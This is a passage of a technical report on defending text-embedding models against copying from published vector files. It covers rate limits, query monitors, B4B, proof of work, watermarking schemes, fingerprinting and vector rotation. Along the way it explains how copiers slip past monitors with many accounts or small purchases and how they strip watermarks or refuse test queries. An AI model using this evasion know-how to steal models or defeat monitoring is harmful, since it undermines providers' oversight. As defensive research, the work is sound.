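The files matter most for retired models. Companies may still have old databases and backups containing vectors from Cohere's embed-multilingual-v2.0, for example. Even deleted entries can stay recoverable in some databases, according to *Ghost Vectors*. Cohere no longer sells embeddings from this model, but the 2022 Wikipedia files still provide the pairs of text and vectors needed to attack the old databases. A copy of a retired model has little commercial value, but an old medical record can be as sensitive as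 a new one. Customers who move to a newer model can protect themselves by destroying the old vectors, including those in backups.

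## Rate limits, query monitoring and pricing

A provider can make copying through its API harder by limiting how fast customers can send requests, raising prices, looking for suspicious requests, or giving suspicious accounts less accurate vectors. These controls act on requests, and training on a downloaded file involves none, so they affect only copiers who still have to buy some of their vectors.

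### How slow would the API have to be?

Cohere allows 2,000 texts a minute for embedding on both free trial keys and paid production keys, according to *Different Types of API Keys and Rate Limits*. At that rate, embedding the 8.7 million texts that Tamber and colleagues trained on would take just over three days. Cohere also limits trial keys to 1,000 calls a month, or 96,000 texts at 96 texts per call. That is nearly as many as Tamber and colleagues needed for a copy with 95% of Cohere's TREC score.

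OpenAI limits tokens as well as requests. At its prices, the $88 that Tamber and colleagues estimated for their texts buys about 677 million tokens. Customers in OpenAI's highest tier can send 10 million tokens a minute, enough to embed all the texts in 68 minutes. At the free tier's 40,000 tokens a minute, the job would take less than 12 days. The limits on requests hardly matter, because one request can carry many texts. In *Max Total Embeddings Tokens per Request*, a user of OpenAI's forum posted an error message that gives a maximum of 300,000 tokens per request. At that size, the texts would need at least 2,257 requests, and the lowest paid tier allows 5,000 a minute.

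OpenAI describes its rate limits as a way to share capacity fairly and keep its servers from overloading. The limits rise with spending, so a copier's limit could go up as they buy embeddings.

To stretch 8.7 million texts over a year, Cohere would have to cut its limit to about 16.6 texts a minute, less than a hundredth of the current one. Honest customers would have to wait too:

| Order | At 2,000 texts a minute | At 16.6 texts a minute |
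|---|---|---|
| Copier, 8.7 million texts | 3 days | 1 year |
| Copier, 100,000 texts | 50 minutes | 4.2 days |
| Company indexing 1 million passages | 8.3 hours | 42 days |
| Company indexing 10 million passages | 3.5 days | 14 months |

The company would also need the API to embed its users' searches. At the lower limit, it could embed one search every 3.6 seconds if it used the API for nothing else. The copier could still embed 100,000 texts in less than a week, or open 120 more accounts and finish the full set in three days.

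A provider could keep the default limit low and raise it for customers who explain what they are indexing. Cohere already invites customers to ask for an increase. This policy would be easier on large companies than a low limit for everyone, but it would add work for the provider and delay new customers. It also would not stop an approved customer from later training on the vectors it bought.

Higher prices have the same weakness. Cohere would have to raise its price from $0.10 to about $14.70 per million tokens to make embedding the full MS MARCO set cost $10,000 instead of $68. A company with ten million passages of 104 tokens would then pay about $15,300 instead of $104, and many such companies would switch to an open model. A copier who needs vectors for only 100,000 short texts would pay $109.

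### Recognising copiers by their requests

A provider can look for customers whose queries suggest copying, instead of restricting everyone. PRADA, a detector from 2019, measures the distances between a customer's queries, on the assumption that an honest customer's distances follow a bell curve. It works best against attackers who add artificial queries to real ones, because the artificial queries tend to be unusually close to others. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, point out that it doesn't generalise to attacks that use only natural data. *MISLEADER* (2025) similarly criticises most defences for assuming that a copier's queries look different from ordinary ones. MS MARCO passages are ordinary web text, so such a detector has little basis for flagging them.

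A newer approach compares whole batches of queries. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, embed 1,500 incoming queries and compare them with batches of past honest queries. Their measure, called maximum mean discrepancy, is roughly

(average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within the old batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

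If both batches contain the same mix of subjects, the result is close to zero. The detector raises an alarm when the result exceeds 95% of the values it gets from comparing honest batches with one another. An embedding provider could run this test with little extra computation, since it already computes a vector for every request.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 combinations of honest and copying traffic aimed at language models, and adapted PRADA and another older detector, SEAT, to the same test:

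| Detector | False alarms | Caught when 5% of queries are the copier's | When 10% are | When all are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

The new detector is clearly better, but these tests are easier than monitoring an embedding API would be. The batches from honest users usually came from one kind of task, such as film reviews. A real provider has customers embedding contracts, product listings and encyclopedias, so it would need to define normal traffic separately for each customer or very broadly for all of them. At low attacker shares, the detector also had more trouble with copying queries drawn from Wikipedia text, a likely choice for someone copying an embedding model.

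Copiers can also divide their requests among many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its language model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Split among that many accounts, 8.7 million texts would come to about 363 per account. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence, so a provider can use more than the submitted texts to detect copying.

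Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied what monitors can still detect when a copier hides that evidence. Khilar added 50 cooperating accounts, each sending about as many queries as an ordinary user, to real chatbot traffic. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none of these campaigns. The best group monitor looked for accounts whose subjects shifted in the same direction. On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, this monitor caught every campaign that used questions from a standard training set, with false alarms in about 2% of tests. When half of each account's queries were ordinary messages, it still caught between 50% and 96% of campaigns, depending on the test.

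In those tests, though, the copier controlled a large share of the accounts, at least 14% in the weeks used to develop the monitor. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector with both few false alarms and a useful detection rate. A copier would rarely control even 2.5% of a large provider's accounts.

The monitor also couldn't distinguish copying from honest testing. A simulated group running a standard set of maths questions from ten accounts set off the best monitor every time. The problem is worse for embedding research, because a group that embeds MS MARCO to test a search method sends exactly the same passages as a copier.

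Published vectors may help the provider spot copying attempts. As long as researchers can download the MS MARCO vectors, few of them have a reason to buy all 8.8 million, so such an order is suspicious. If the provider withdraws the vectors, honest groups will start placing the same order. No study has measured this effect, but a provider should consider it before withdrawing the vectors.

### Charging for coverage: B4B

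Some defences act while a customer is buying embeddings, instead of only flagging suspicious use. The best-known one for embedding models is B4B, which Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues tested on image-embedding models in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023). It assumes that an honest customer has one task, such as sorting photographs of clothes, and so receives vectors from a small region of the embedding space, while someone copying the model needs vectors from all of it.

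B4B divides the space into 4,096 regions, called buckets, so that similar vectors usually land in the same one. It records the fraction of buckets that each account has reached, c, and adds random noise to every number in the returned vectors. With the settings in the main experiments, the noise has a standard deviation of

σ = 0.000001 × (1,000,000^(c / 0.8) − 1)

The noise is tiny at first and then grows very quickly. The last column below shows what it would do to a text vector of length 1 with 1,024 numbers, like those of Cohere's third-generation models:

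| Buckets reached | Noise, σ | Approximate cosine with the true vector |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0002 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.006 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The honest tasks that Dubiński and colleagues tried stayed below 30% after 50,000 queries, while varied images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, reached about 80% after 100,000. On CIFAR10, a test of recognising ten kinds of object, an honest customer's accuracy fell only from 90.4% to 90.2%. The accuracy of a copy trained on 100,000 ImageNet queries fell from 68.1% to 12.0%, barely better than guessing. A copy trained on only 50,000 queries did better, at 35.7%.

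To discourage people from using several accounts, B4B also changes the vectors differently for each account, for example by shuffling their numbers. Vectors from two accounts then don't match, so a copier has to send some of the same queries from both to learn how to convert one set into the other. The copy scored 39.6% with 50,000 queries from each of two accounts, but 26.6% with about 100,000 queries divided among six accounts, because the copier used more of them for conversion.

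These results are strong, but they depend on honest customers embedding a narrow range of data. A law firm embedding contracts may do that, but a company that indexes news or the general web doesn't, so B4B would ruin its search along with the copier's training data. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test text embeddings or search, so nobody knows how many of an embedding provider's real customers would cross the threshold.

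*ADAGE* (2025) applies a similar defence, including separate changes for each account, to models of graphs (networks of linked items). In *BESA* (2025), Ren, Liang and colleagues studied related defences that blur, round or partly erase a model's vectors. They trained one set of models to recognise the defence from the altered vectors and another to undo much of the damage, which raised the accuracy of copies by up to 24.63%. They classify B4B as a detection method and object that abnormal queries are hard to define in practice.

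### Charging in computation

Dubiński and colleagues mention other penalties that a provider could tie to coverage, including higher prices, delays and compulsory computation. Dziedzic and colleagues had already tried compulsory computation with calibrated proof of work, in which the customer's computer has to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. It must find an ending for a given string so that a hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed-length string of bits, produces a result starting with a required number of zeros. Getting k zeros takes 2^k attempts on average, so 10 more zeros make the puzzle about 1,000 times harder. The provider can check the solution with a single hash calculation.

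The difficulty of an account's puzzles depends on how much the account seems to have learned about the model. To estimate this, the provider trains 50 or 250 smaller models on separate parts of its data and has them vote on each query. Queries on which they disagree count as more revealing. If an account's total is far from an honest customer's after the same number of queries, its puzzles become exponentially harder.

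Honest customers waited less than twice as long. In a test with photographs of house numbers, an attacker who sent unrelated images needed 33,413 seconds instead of 833, about 40 times as long. But an attacker who sent ordinary pictures of house numbers needed 286 seconds instead of 278 and produced the most accurate copy, at 97.2%.

Someone copying a text embedding model with MS MARCO is much more like the second attacker, since web passages are normal input for such a model. The method would also need a new measure of what a query reveals, because the smaller models vote on categories and an embedding model doesn't output categories.

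Defences for chatbots may not work for embedding models either. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) addresses copying through multiple accounts, and Khilar describes its method as controlling the randomness in a model's text generation. An embedding model has no such randomness, because customers need the same text to produce the same vector every time.

### A download with a small purchase

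Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* that query detectors monitor only the submitted queries, not the copier's training or the finished copy. Such a detector could easily miss the copier described earlier, who downloads the passage vectors and buys only the query vectors.

The experiments by Tamber and colleagues show roughly how small that order could be. After they set some texts aside, their training data contained about 709,000 queries and 8 million passages, so queries made up 8% of it. A random sample of 100,000 texts would contain about 8,100 queries. The table compares buying all the texts with buying only the queries:

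| Training set | Texts to buy without the file | Texts to buy with the file | Time for the smaller purchase at 2,000 a minute | At 16.6 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 texts | 100,000 | about 8,100 | 4 minutes | 8 hours |
| 8.7 million texts | 8.7 million | about 709,000 | 6 hours | 30 days |

For the smaller training set, even the extremely low rate limit would delay the purchase by only a few hours.

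No study has tested a copy trained on downloaded passage embeddings and bought query embeddings, so this is an inference from published results. It is fairly safe, because the training data would be the same kind that produced a copy with 95% of Cohere's TREC score. Cohere's BEIR files also contain some query embeddings, so a copier might not need to buy any. It is less clear whether a few thousand queries would be enough alongside millions of passages, or for a copy that has to work well beyond web search.

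An order for 8,100 short questions would look to the provider like traffic from a small search site. B4B would count only the buckets those questions reached, not the millions of vectors in the published file. The questions might cover a lot of the embedding space, but so would the questions on any general search site.

A copier interested in one specialist subject could look even less suspicious. Suppose the file covers general web text and the copier buys vectors only for court judgments. B4B would treat the account as an ideal user, because its queries serve one narrow task. The copier gets broad coverage from the file, without making the wide-ranging queries that B4B is meant to penalise.

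B4B alters vectors differently for each account, which would also conflict with the published files. If the API shuffled the numbers in a new question's vector, researchers could no longer use it to search Cohere's TREC RAG index. Cohere would have to exempt them, which would give copiers a reason to pose as researchers. The published vectors might also weaken the protection, because anyone who bought vectors for the same texts would have both the original and altered versions. Dubiński and colleagues used matched pairs like these to convert vectors between accounts.

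API controls are therefore more useful for models whose vectors nobody has published in bulk, such as Cohere's Embed 5. For embed-english-v3.0, they can restrict which vectors a copier adds to the published file, but the copier can still train on the vectors already in it.

### Limiting the download

A provider could instead limit what people download, most simply by publishing only a sample. But a sample small enough to hinder copying is too small for most research. Tamber and colleagues got a good copy of Cohere's model from 100,000 texts and didn't test fewer, so a cautious provider would have to stay well below that number.

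| Use | What a sample of 10,000 texts would allow |
|---|---|
| Teaching code | Most exercises, since Cohere's notebook uses 1,000 passages and Vespa's uses 10,000 |
| Baseline for a paid model | Complete tests on the smallest BEIR datasets, but not on MS MARCO |
| Benchmark of nearest-neighbour search | Little, because comparing a query with all 10,000 vectors is already fast |
| Shared task such as TREC RAG | Almost nothing, because teams have to search all 113.5 million passages |

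Researchers can't estimate the missing MS MARCO score from a sample of passages. Even a sample that included all the judged passages would give a score that is too high, because search gets easier when there are fewer wrong passages to choose from. A limit of 10,000 pairs also wouldn't protect old databases of private text, since Chen and colleagues needed only about 1,000 pairs for their inversion attack.

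If the provider publishes a sample, everyone should get the same one. If each user got a separate random sample, people could combine them into a larger set, and their results would be harder to compare.

Limiting each registered user to one download would hinder copying less than an equivalent limit on API requests, because one download gives a copier everything in the file, while an API customer needs a new request for every text. The rule would mostly inconvenience researchers who change computers, lose a file or run automated tests that fetch the data each time. Registration might discourage some copiers by recording their names, but only if the file never reached a public mirror.

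Slowing the download wouldn't help much either. At one megabyte a second, the vectors for the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages, about 36 gigabytes, would download in 10 hours, while training a BERT large copy takes 11 days. At the same speed, a TREC RAG team would wait more than five days for its 465 gigabytes.

These limits cannot affect copies people already have, so for the files Cohere has released, a new limit would mainly hinder researchers who request the data later.

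## Watermarks in published vectors

A watermark doesn't stop anyone from training a copy on published vectors, but it may help the provider detect the copy afterwards. The provider hides a small secret pattern in the vectors before publishing them, and a model trained to copy them learns the pattern too. If the provider later suspects a particular model, it can send that model some texts and look for the pattern in the vectors it returns.

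Researchers designed and tested the schemes below for vectors sold through an API. How well the schemes would work in a downloadable file is mostly inferred rather than tested.

### Moving vectors towards a secret target

Most later work builds on EmbMarker, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2023. The provider chooses a secret target vector and a secret list of trigger words, which are neither very common nor very rare. It then mixes the target into the vector of every text that contains trigger words:

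marked vector = normalise((1 − μ) × original + μ × target)

"Normalise" means scaling the result back to length 1. The weight μ is the number of trigger words in the text divided by a maximum, m, and capped at 1. A text with no trigger words therefore keeps its original vector, and a text with m or more gets the target vector.

In the honey example, suppose m is 4, the target is (0, 0, 1) and "nectar" is a trigger word. The nectar passage has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and contains one trigger word, so μ is 0.25:

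0.75 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.45, 0.6, 0.25)

Scaled to length 1, this vector is (0.57, 0.76, 0.32). The passage's cosine with the target rises from 0 to 0.32, and its cosine with its original vector is 0.95. Its score for the query about honey falls from 0.96 to 0.91, still far above the candle passage's 0.36.

A copy trained on many such vectors learns to move texts with trigger words towards the target. To test a suspect model, the provider sends it some texts with trigger words and some without, and calculates

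difference = average cosine with the target for trigger texts − average cosine with the target for other texts

The difference should be close to zero for an unrelated model, but it can also be small for a real copy. In *RegionMarker* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), it was only about 0.04 when a descendant of EmbMarker was tested on film reviews. Researchers therefore run a statistical test on the two sets of cosines, which gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. In most of the papers, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a successful detection.

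WARDEN extends EmbMarker by using several targets, each with its own list of trigger words. EspeW puts the mark in only some of the numbers in each vector. Shetty (2025), in *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models*, proposes a different approach called WET, which has no trigger words. It multiplies every vector by a secret matrix T:

marked vector = T × original

To test a suspect model, the provider multiplies the model's vectors by T⁺, a matrix that reverses T, and compares the results with its own original vectors. The two sets should nearly match if the suspect model was trained on marked vectors.

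### How copiers remove the marks

EmbMarker moves all its marked vectors towards the same point, and the WARDEN paper shows that a copier can exploit this. The copier groups similar vectors, compares them with another model's vectors to find the ones that look out of place, and removes the directions those vectors share. This attack is known as CSE, for clustering, selection and elimination.

WARDEN's extra targets make the common direction harder to find. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites WARDEN's own results, in which an attacker could reconstruct a target with a cosine similarity of 0.99 when there were two targets and 0.95 when there were five. However, versions with three or more targets sometimes falsely flagged unmarked models.

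Shetty found that a copier can also remove the trigger words by rewording each text several times, getting a vector for each version and training on the average. Many of the rewordings lack the trigger words, so the average contains less of the target. WET resists this attack because it marks every vector, whatever words the text contains.

But WET's test works only if every number stays in its place. If a copier reorders the numbers, as in the reshuffled copy in the honey example, T⁺ no longer recovers the original vectors. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a test that compares vectors with a stored vector may fail if a copier rotates all the vectors, rescales them or shifts them by the same amount. For example, a rotation that makes every vector point the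 opposite way changes the sign of EmbMarker's difference. Combining all three changes lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points on four text classification tasks.

A copier can't rotate its vectors if it wants them to stay compatible with the teacher's. It could keep an unrotated version for private use, but the provider would have no access to it and so couldn't test it.

In *From Essence to Defense*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a copier who tries to recognise watermark tests. Texts packed with trigger words look different from ordinary requests, so the copier's service can detect them and return random vectors. This defeated EmbMarker, WARDEN and EspeW on all four datasets in the study, but not WET.

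Chen, Liang and colleagues compared several schemes, including their own GeoMark, under the same conditions. The teacher was OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and the copies started from BERT. The four datasets contained film reviews, emails and two sets of news articles. The table shows on how many of the four the provider could still detect the mark:

| Scheme | No attack | CSE | Rewording by a language model | Numbers moved to new places |
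|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARDEN | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| EspeW | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| WET | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| GeoMark | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

WARDEN's watermark remains detectable after the numbers in each vector are reordered because the provider can choose a target text instead of a fixed target vector. The provider embeds that text with the suspect model, and the resulting vector has its numbers in the same new order as the model's other vectors.

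These results are inconsistent between papers. EspeW withstood CSE on all four datasets here but failed in tests by Li and colleagues. WARDEN withstood CSE on the emails here but failed in tests by Yang and colleagues, although all three papers used the same teacher and copies based on BERT. In each paper, the only scheme to pass every test was the one that paper introduced, so a new scheme will probably do worse once other people attack it.

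In the same comparison, removing a mark with CSE also cut accuracy on the film reviews from about 93% to between 87% and 89%, though accuracy on the emails rose slightly.

### Marks that depend on meaning

Three newer schemes select which texts to mark based on meaning instead of words. A reworded text usually keeps its mark, and the provider can test a suspected copy of its model with ordinary sentences.

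RegionMarker, which Yang and colleagues published in November 2025, uses a secret matrix to compress each vector to four numbers. Four secret planes divide this space into 2⁴ = 16 regions, and a text's region depends on which side of each plane it falls. The provider picks three of the 16 regions, or about 20%, and gives each its own target vector. It then mixes a fixed 20% of that target into the vector of every text in the region.

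For each region, the provider tests whether the suspect model places that region's texts unusually close to their target. The provider then bases its decision on the smallest p-value. Yang and colleagues detected the mark on the film reviews and the emails after every attack they tried, although the p-value for CSE on the film reviews was close to the 0.05 limit.

Taking the smallest p-value makes false alarms more likely. With three independent tests at 0.05, a model that wasn't trained on marked vectors has a 14% chance of being flagged by at least one. A bigger problem is that texts in one region may be close to a target because of what they mean. Chen, Liang and colleagues reimplemented RegionMarker and ran its test on copies trained on unmarked vectors. The test wrongly detected a mark on three of the four datasets, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ on two of them. No official code was available,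 so they worked from the published description, and the original may do better.

Li and colleagues provide some independent support for this criticism. Their December 2025 scheme, SemMark, also divides the space into regions, but marks half of them. When they tried a single fixed target, the test flagged unmarked models on all four datasets. On two of the datasets, the texts in the marked regions were further from the target than the other texts, the opposite of what a watermark would cause.

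The finished version of SemMark has no fixed target. A small neural network, M, computes a different mark for each vector, and similar texts get similar marks:

marked vector = normalise((1 − u) × original + u × M(original))

The weight u is at most 0.30 and is larger for texts with few close neighbours, where a change is less noticeable. The provider then checks whether the suspect's vectors are closer to their predicted marks in the marked regions than elsewhere. For marked copies, the p-value stayed below 10⁻⁵ after every attack, and for unmarked ones it was above 0.17.

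GeoMark, the scheme by Chen, Liang and colleagues from April 2026, returns to a single target, the vector of a real text. To reduce false alarms, it marks only texts that are far from the target to begin with. The provider chooses five anchor texts that are as far as possible from the target and from one another. It then marks the 4% of texts nearest to each anchor, or up to 20% of all texts:

marked vector = normalise(original + 0.4 × target)

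The provider asks the suspect to embed the target text, some texts from near the anchors and some from elsewhere. Without an attack, the p-value for marked copies was below 10⁻¹⁰ on all four datasets. After an attack, it was still below 0.002 in every case. Unmarked copies gave p-values above 0.38. Choosing the anchors at random was less reliable, and some runs on unmarked copies gave p-values below 0.05.

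GeoMark looks like the best starting point of the three for a provider that wants to mark a file, since its formula is simple and the paper takes false alarms seriously. But the paper tests for false alarms on copies of the same unmarked model, not on a wide range of unrelated models, which would be a more important test before accusing anyone.

### What a mark does to search

None of these papers measures search quality. They measure accuracy on classification tasks, which hardly changes, and the cosine between marked and original vectors:

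| Scheme | Cosine with the original vectors | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| EmbMarker | 0.98 | Li and colleagues |
| WARDEN | 0.97 to 0.98 | Both papers |
| EspeW | 0.92 to 0.97 | Both papers |
| WET | −0.01 to 0.29 | Both papers |
| SemMark | 0.94 to 0.97 | Li and colleagues |
| GeoMark | 0.98 | Chen, Liang and colleagues |

WET would make a published file incompatible with the provider's normal API. A researcher could search the file only with query vectors that the provider had multiplied by the same matrix.

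The other schemes change the vectors by about as much as a good copy's vectors differ from the original's. The first LEAF student lost only about 4% of its teacher's BEIR score, so these watermarks would probably cause only a small loss too. The comparison isn't exact, because a watermark moves whole groups of passages in the same direction, while a copy's errors point in many directions.

Marking vectors with GeoMark's formula can change which passage ranks first in a search. Suppose the right answer to a query scores 0.80, a worse passage scores 0.76, and the query and both passages are at right angles to the target. If the provider marks only the right answer, the right answer's score falls to 0.80 / √1.16 = 0.74, and the worse passage ranks first. If the provider also marks the query's vector, the right answer scores (0.80 + 0.16) / 1.16 = 0.83 and ranks first again, while the worse passage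 scores 0.71. The damage therefore depends on whether the query vectors carry the same mark, so a file of marked passages may not work well with unmarked queries from the API.

A researcher could measure the loss in retrieval quality with little computation by adding a watermark to the vectors in Cohere's BEIR files and recomputing nDCG@10. A provider could run the same test before each release and publish the scores with and without the watermark, so that researchers would know how far the file's retrieval quality differs from the paid model's.

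A watermark would barely affect benchmarks of nearest-neighbour search, because the publisher can compute the true neighbours after adding it. It would matter more to researchers testing the paid model's search quality.

### Marking a file instead of an API

A watermark can only protect future releases. Cohere could replace its existing files with marked versions, but people would still have the old ones, and anyone with both could see which vectors had changed.

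For a new release, the main danger is that the copier can buy an unmarked vector for the same text. With EmbMarker or GeoMark, the copier could compare a few thousand bought vectors with the published ones to find which texts are marked and the direction of the target. WET would be at least as exposed, because for vectors of 1,024 numbers, about 1,024 suitable pairs of bought and published vectors are enough to calculate its entire matrix. At 74 tokens per text, buying the vectors for those pairs would cost less than a cent.

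The provider can prevent this comparison by putting the same mark in its API. But then every customer gets slightly altered vectors, and the mark no longer shows whether a copier used the file or the API. The comparison is harder with a retired model because the provider no longer sells its clean vectors, though former customers may still have some.

Copiers also have unlimited time to study a published file, and the provider can't change the watermark in copies that people have already downloaded. With an API, the provider can change its triggers or targets for later customers, although copiers can still study the vectors they have collected. If one person works out the watermark in a published file and posts a cleaned version, everyone else can use it.

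A file helps the provider by containing vectors only for the original texts, so a copier can't reword the texts and average the resulting vectors without going back to the API. Collections with many near-duplicate passages might partly substitute for rewording, though nobody has tested this.

| Way to avoid detection | Against an API | Against a published file |
|---|---|---|
| Removing common directions (CSE) | Possible with the vectors collected | Possible, and one person can share the result |
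| Rewording and averaging | Possible, at the price of extra vectors | Not possible with the file alone |
| Comparing with clean vectors | Only if there is an unmarked source | Possible if the API or an older file is unmarked |
| Rotating the copy's vectors | Possible | Possible |
| Refusing test queries | Possible if the copy runs on the copier's server | Possible if the copy runs on the copier's server |

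The column for published files is reasoning from how the schemes work, since none of the papers tested a file.

A copy would probably learn the mark even if the copier trained it on only a small part of the file. If a provider marked 20% of the MS MARCO passages, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about 20,000 marked ones. The four datasets in the watermarking studies have between about 33,000 and 160,000 texts, and copies trained on them learned the marks. A copier who also bought unmarked vectors for other texts would weaken the mark, but no study has measured by how much.

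If Cohere used a different secret target for each of its Wikipedia, BEIR and TREC RAG releases, a test could show which release a copier had used, which marking an API can't do. Such a test might have shown where the training vectors for the six-layer BERT on Hugging Face came from, although that copy is so rough that a faint mark might not have survived.

Putting a different watermark in each person's download would also identify who copied the model. But researchers would then have slightly different vectors, and two people could find the marks by comparing their files.

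### Recognising a copy without a mark

A provider that has already published unmarked vectors has to rely on the model's natural characteristics. Researchers call this fingerprinting.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose a fingerprint that still works if the copier has rotated, rescaled or shifted the vectors. The provider gets the suspect's vectors, pᵢ, for the same N texts as its own vectors, qᵢ. It then finds the scale α, rotation R and shift d that bring the two sets closest together, and measures the distance that remains:

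s = (1/N) × sum over i of |αRpᵢ + d − qᵢ|²

A small s suggests copying. To judge whether s is small enough, the provider also measures the aligned suspect's distance from several other models. If the suspect is much closer to the provider's model than to the others, the provider concludes that the suspect is a copy.

The method detected copies of ada-002 on all four text datasets, with p-values of 0.001 or less, even after all three changes together. It needed about 2,000 texts to work reliably. The copies were also unusually accurate, with an average squared distance from the original of 0.02 to 0.03 after alignment, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.985 or more.

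However, the comparison is biased against a suspect model that isn't a copy. The provider chooses the scale, rotation and shift that bring the suspect closest to its own model, then uses the same settings to measure the suspect's distance from the comparison models. This would make almost any suspect look somewhat closer to the provider's model. The text experiments also used only three comparison models, all of them ada-002 with a small extra network added. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report no test on a suspect that wasn't a copy, so their results show that the method can detect copies but not that it avoids flagging other models.

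The alignment also assumes that both models return vectors with the same number of dimensions. A copier may change that number by discarding the linear layer or by training on similarity scores, as in *Giga-Embeddings*. The provider would then have to compare similarities between texts instead of the vectors themselves. GeoMark's test already does this, using only cosines between the suspect's own vectors.

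Sometimes the provider can't see any vectors because the suspect model is part of a search engine or chatbot. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, show how to identify the model behind such a system from its answers. They tested their method on 53 models. It had access to 19 as candidates and was supposed to label the other 34 "unknown".

When the system showed its results in order, Garra and colleagues classified all 53 models correctly using 20 ordinary queries and the top two passages for each. When it showed three unordered passages per query, they used queries with unusual endings that push an unrelated passage into the top results of one particular model. Such a query put its passage in the top three 91% of the time on the intended model and 3% of the time on others, and the success rate for classifying models was 94.3%. The success rate was 92.5% when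 the system showed only a chatbot's answer.

This is a good way to find out whether a service runs a particular model, but not whether it runs a copy of that model. The test with ordinary queries accepts a candidate model only if the candidate finds the same passages as the system for every query, so the test would usually label a distilled copy "unknown".

One of the 53 models allows a rough check of whether the method can detect copies. It is the larger of the students that Jina AI distilled from Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which was among the 19 candidates. Since the method classified every model correctly when given the ordered results, it must have labelled the student "unknown". Garra and colleagues counted this as a success because they wanted to identify the exact model, but a provider looking for copies would consider it a miss. Jina trained the student further after distillation, so a copy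 without that extra training might be easier to recognise.

The specially written queries may be more promising, because they sometimes work on related models. Tests with them misidentified one Nomic model as a later version of it. But they also misidentified gte-base as bge-base, and Garra and colleagues could find no equally direct relationship between those two. A provider would need to test many known copies and many independent models before treating a match as evidence of copying. Researchers could begin with LEAF's students and their teachers, which are public.

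Another approach would be to compare how closely a suspect model matches the provider's model on published texts and on similar texts the provider has never published. A copy trained on the file should match a little better on the texts it has seen. The gap might be very small for a copy trained on millions of passages, and it wouldn't distinguish downloaded vectors from vectors bought for the same public texts. No study has tried this with embedding models and published files.

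### What a court or platform would need

A small p-value shows that two groups of texts differ in a suspect model's embeddings, but not why. The unmarked models that failed RegionMarker's test had tiny p-values because the texts really did differ, for reasons unrelated to copying. Adding more test texts can make a p-value smaller without making copying more likely. In one of SemMark's tests, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰ although the average cosines differed by only 0.0013.

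A court or a platform such as Hugging Face would therefore need to see results from the same test on many models that were not trained on the provider's vectors, including models trained on the same public texts. It would also need to know how many models the provider had tested. At a significance threshold of 0.05, a provider that tests 200 models that are not copies should expect to wrongly flag about ten of them.

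The provider must also show that it chose the mark before it saw the suspect model. Otherwise it could try a thousand targets on an innocent model, find about 50 with a p-value below 0.05 and present the best one. To rule this out, it could deposit the secret target and the test texts with a third party, or publish a cryptographic hash of them, on the day it releases the file.

An independent expert should then be able to repeat the test. If the suspect model runs as an online service, its owner can change it or refuse the test queries after hearing of the accusation, so the provider needs a reliable record of the original answers. A platform that hosts the model's weights can run the test itself, so the owner can't filter the queries.

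Proving a mark usually means revealing it. An API provider can then switch to a new mark, but a published file keeps the old one, and later copiers will know what to remove. A provider that expects more than one dispute could hide several independent marks in the file and reveal one at a time. It would have to ensure that the extra marks didn't cause more false alarms, as they did with WARDEN.

Even a convincing mark shows only that a model learned from the marked vectors, directly or indirectly. A developer might have trained on the output of someone else's copy without knowing its origin, and the new model could have inherited the mark. A court would want training records, download logs or the code that loaded the file to establish who did the copying. It would also have to decide whether the licence allowed the training.

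## Publishing less than the full vectors

A watermark leaves the copier's training data almost intact. A provider could instead change the published data so that researchers can still use it but a copier learns less from it.

### Rotating the vectors

One way is to multiply every published vector, for queries and passages alike, by the same secret orthogonal matrix Q. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them. By definition QᵀQ = I, the identity matrix, so for any two vectors a and b

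(Qa) · (Qb) = aᵀQᵀQb = aᵀb = a · b

Setting b equal to a shows that lengths also stay the same, so every cosine does too. Each passage therefore keeps its rank for each published query, and nDCG@10 doesn't change.

Take an example with two numbers per vector, where Q is a quarter turn that sends (x, y) to (−y, x):

| Text | Original vector | Published vector |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
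| Right passage | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Wrong passage | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Rotating all the vectors together leaves the query's dot products unchanged, at 0.96 with the right passage and 0.28 with the wrong one. But if someone searches the published passages with the query's vector from the live API, the right passage scores −0.28 and the wrong one 0.96. A copy trained on the rotated file would also misrank passages embedded by the live model, so the rotation does prevent people from mixing rotated vectors with the live model's. It also stops researchers from searching the file with new questions, unless the provider rotates the questions' vectors for them.

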